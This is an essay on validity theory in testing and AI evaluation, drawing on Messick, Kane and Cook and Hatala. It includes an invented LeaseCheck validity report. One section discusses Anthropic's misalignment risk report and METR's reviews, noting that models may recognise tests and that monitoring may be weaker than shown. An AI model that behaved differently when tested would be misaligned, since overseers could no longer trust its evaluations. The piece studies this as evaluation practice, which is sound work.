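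Invented figures can illustrate the first two. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The college is 50 per cent sure that the remedial course helps, so the study will either raise its confidence to 80 per cent or lower it to 20. The college is 95 per cent sure that the answer key is correct, and an equally accurate study would raise that to 99 per cent or lower it to 83. If the college acts on any claim it is more than 60 per cent sure of, only the study of the remedial course could change what it does.

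The time each check takes can reverse the order. The trial of the remedial course takes a year, but a lecturer can work through the answer key in an afternoon. The college should check the key first, because a wrong key would also spoil the trial by sending the wrong students into it.

A study's leverage depends on who disagrees. Lecturers who believe in the remedial course could dismiss a comparison between students who chose it and students who did not, since the two groups may differ in motivation. They would find a randomised trial harder to dismiss, especially if they had agreed beforehand what result would change their minds.

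How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Cook and Hatala want more and better evidence where a wrong decision would do more harm.

### Narrowing the claim or rejecting the test

When an inference fails, the validator can often keep the part of the claim that does not depend on it. If scores hold up in only one scaffold, the validator can limit the claim to that scaffold. If they don't predict results at work, they may still describe performance on the test's own tasks. If a decision based on the scores does no good, the interpretation of the scores may still be valid. The prostate test, for instance, remains useful for following the disease in men already diagnosed and treated.

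Scoring faults are more serious because every later inference depends on the score. An evaluator should correct the fault and rescore the answers, or withdraw the score if that isn't possible. Giving up a test also makes sense when the only claim left is too narrow to be useful. For example, a company choosing a programming assistant gains little from knowing that a model passes one set of faulty tests.

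A validation report should let readers reach their own judgement. Cook and Hatala object to the bare label "validated", which means only that someone has collected evidence. Readers cannot tell from it whether the evidence was favourable, what gaps remain, or which people and settings the evidence covers. Cook and Hatala compare the validator to a lawyer presenting an honest case to a jury of potential users, each of whom must decide whether the case holds for their own purpose.

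Anthropic has given similar advice about safety tests of AI models. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, recording the test settings so others can reproduce the result, and checking AI graders against human experts. It also admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

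### A risk report that may have reached the right answer

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, the third of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

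Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start even, and each finding is three times as likely if the model is not misaligned. Four independent findings would make the odds 3⁴, or 81, to 1 against misalignment, a chance of about 1.2 per cent. If a single hidden problem could have produced all four findings, they might count as no more than one, and the chance would be 25 per cent. One such problem, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

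The conclusion can hold even if one of the eight claims fails, as long as another is strong enough. For example, a misaligned model might still do no great harm, because it lacks the ability or because safeguards stop it, and Anthropic makes separate claims about both.

METR's reviewers found roughly this in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". More damagingly, they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is hardly evidence if the check would probably give it whether the risk was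 high or low. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged its argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. METR (2026) had more evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

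METR agreed with Anthropic, but the basis for that agreement is more important. Support that comes from the models' limited capabilities will weaken as they improve, and the evidence about alignment was not strong enough to replace it.

METR had much more access for a second review, which also gave different verdicts on related claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company deciding whether to strengthen its precautions would need to know both verdicts.

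### Contest scores and open problems

The claim that AI models could reason about mathematics in general gained good support only after people had begun making it. In 2025, contest scores alone supported it weakly. Many contest problems resemble published ones, so a model might have relied on a large stock of known techniques.

By late 2026 models had proved major open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, mentioned a claimed proof made with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A computer-checked proof of an open problem removes two rival explanations that contest scores had left open, because a model could not have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and a lenient marker could not have passed a faulty one.

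A critic who said in 2025 that the scores did not justify the broad claim was right, and the later proofs do not change that. They support the claim, but they do not improve the earlier argument for it, and they are evidence about the models of 2026 rather than the ones that earned the contest scores. A proof shows that a system can succeed but not how often it does, so an engineer who wants a model to check calculations still needs its error rate on calculations like theirs.

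Messick described validity as "an evolving property", which suits AI especially well because the models keep changing. Support for the mathematical claim grew as the models improved, but the same improvement could weaken the main support for Anthropic's claim about risk. Any judgement about a model should therefore state its date and the model's version number.

### More praised than practised

If validity keeps evolving, testers can never finish validating anything, and they may reasonably ask whether the theory is useful to them. Cook and Hatala add that each new question or examination station in effect creates a new instrument, so the number of instruments to validate keeps growing too.

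Many testers do not seem to follow the theory. *Educational assessments in entry-level physical therapy education* (Tappan, Holland and Roth, 2026) reviewed 139 studies of 92 assessments of students' knowledge and skills. Only 7 studies (5.0 per cent) used a contemporary framework such as Messick's or Kane's, while 64.0 per cent used the older division into content, criterion and construct validity. The age of the studies can't explain much of this, because 73.4 per cent appeared in 2010 or later, more than a decade after the *Standards* dropped that division.

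The vocabulary would matter little if the evidence were good, but the evidence was generally weak. Tappan and colleagues rated it from 0 (no evidence) to 3 under each of the *Standards*' five sources, and the median was 0 or 1 for every source. A study could get a 1 for relations with other variables by showing that more advanced students scored higher, which would be true of almost any test of something students learn on the course. It could get a 1 for consequences just by discussing them. Content was the most commonly covered source, with some evidence for 70.0 per cent of the assessments.

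The physical therapy review covers only one profession and left out licensing examinations, whose developers may do more thorough work. But Cook and Hatala cite a 2013 review of over 400 studies of simulation-based assessments in the health professions, which also found serious and frequent shortcomings in the evidence. Nearly half of the AI benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues examined gave no evidence of validity. These surveys do not cover all of testing, but they strongly suggest that the problem is not limited to physical therapy.

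The theory is partly to blame. Cook and Hatala say that the five sources of evidence give incomplete guidance on what to study first, so a teacher with little time could easily spend it calculating another reliability coefficient. Kane argues that a tester needs evidence only for the inferences that the claim depends on. A teacher who wants to know whether students can fit a knee brace can watch them fit several, without needing a theory of clinical competence. This greatly reduces the work, provided nobody later cites the result as proof of clinical competence.

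Existing evidence can reduce it further. Strictly, evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and learners that produced it, but Cook and Hatala accept that testers routinely reuse it, and ask them to consider whether the differences matter. They also offer eight steps, which can serve as headings for a short report:

1. Define the construct and the proposed interpretation.
2. State the decision that the scores will inform.
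3. List the assumptions and decide which most need evidence.
4. Find, adapt or create an instrument.
5. Appraise existing evidence and collect more where necessary.
6. Keep track of practical matters such as cost.
7. Write the validity argument.
8. Judge whether the evidence supports the intended use.

The eighth step also suggests when to stop. Once no affordable study could plausibly change the decision, the tester can act, and reopen the question when the test, the people or the use changes. The work may therefore have to resume, but it need not be continuous. This answers the complaint about principle better than the one about practice, since a short template will not help much if journals and employers never ask for the results.

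### Sharing the answers

AI evaluators could spread the work among many people. Every run of a benchmark produces a record of each question, answer and mark, but evaluators often discard it after calculating the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that they publish these records in a common format, and describes OpenEval, a public collection of them. OpenEval holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each entry stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, and records the model's settings, so researchers can later check whether a change in the prompt might explain a difference in scores.

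Such records allow checks that the benchmark's makers never planned. If 30 per cent of the strongest models answer a question correctly, compared with 70 per cent of the weakest, the answer key may well be wrong, and a researcher can find that question without reading the thousands of others. A researcher who has only total scores can't explain even a general rise in them. Models released after June 2024 tended to score higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than models from before November 2023 had scored on MMLU, its easier predecessor. The higher scores might reflect greater ability, contamination or both.

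An obvious objection is that published questions end up in training data. The proposal describes this problem as manageable and less harmful than basing decisions on poorly validated scores. That seems right for benchmarks whose questions are already public. When the questions are secret, evaluators could publish the marks by question number and release the text when they retire the questions, though outsiders could not judge the content until then. The proposal exempts cases where release would be illegal or unethical.

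### A one-page validity report

The report below is about LeaseCheck, an invented benchmark on which AI models read tenancy agreements and list the unlawful clauses. A housing charity wants to know whether its advisers can rely on one of the models. The benchmark's makers wanted to say that the model understands housing law, but nobody had compared the model's score with other measures of legal skill, so the report makes a narrower claim.

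| Heading | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given the typed lease of a whole house or flat, model M (version 3) finds most clauses that break any of 20 listed rules. |
| Use | Advisers consult the model's list when they check a client's lease. |
| Score | The model found 910 of 1,000 unlawful clauses in 300 leases: 91 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 88 to 94. |
| Content | Two housing lawyers took the rules from the charity's files. The rules cover about 90 per cent of past complaints. There are no leases for shared houses. |
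| Substantive | Testers made 100 unlawful clauses lawful by changing a few words. The model stopped flagging 93 of them, so it seldom relies on keywords alone. |
| Structural | Missed clauses and false alarms have separate scores, because avoiding false alarms does not make up for missing a clause. The model wrongly flagged 1.2 clauses per lease. |
| Generalizability | Three runs gave 90, 91 and 92 per cent. On photographed leases the model found only 74 per cent. |
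| External | In 60 unpublished leases from the charity's own clients, the model found 120 of 140 unlawful clauses (86 per cent). |
| Consequential | The model missed 20 clauses in those 60 leases. Advisers who read the lease before seeing the list caught 14 of them, making 134 of 140 in all. Advisers who saw the list first caught 8, making 128. |
| Weakest point | Advisers may read less carefully once they have seen the list. With only 20 missed clauses, the size of this effect is uncertain. |
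| Permitted conclusion | Advisers may use the model as a second reader of typed leases for whole homes, after reading the lease themselves. They may not tell a tenant that a lease is lawful because the model found nothing, or rely on the model for photographed leases or shared houses. |
| Next review | When the model's version or the housing rules change, and within a year in any case. |
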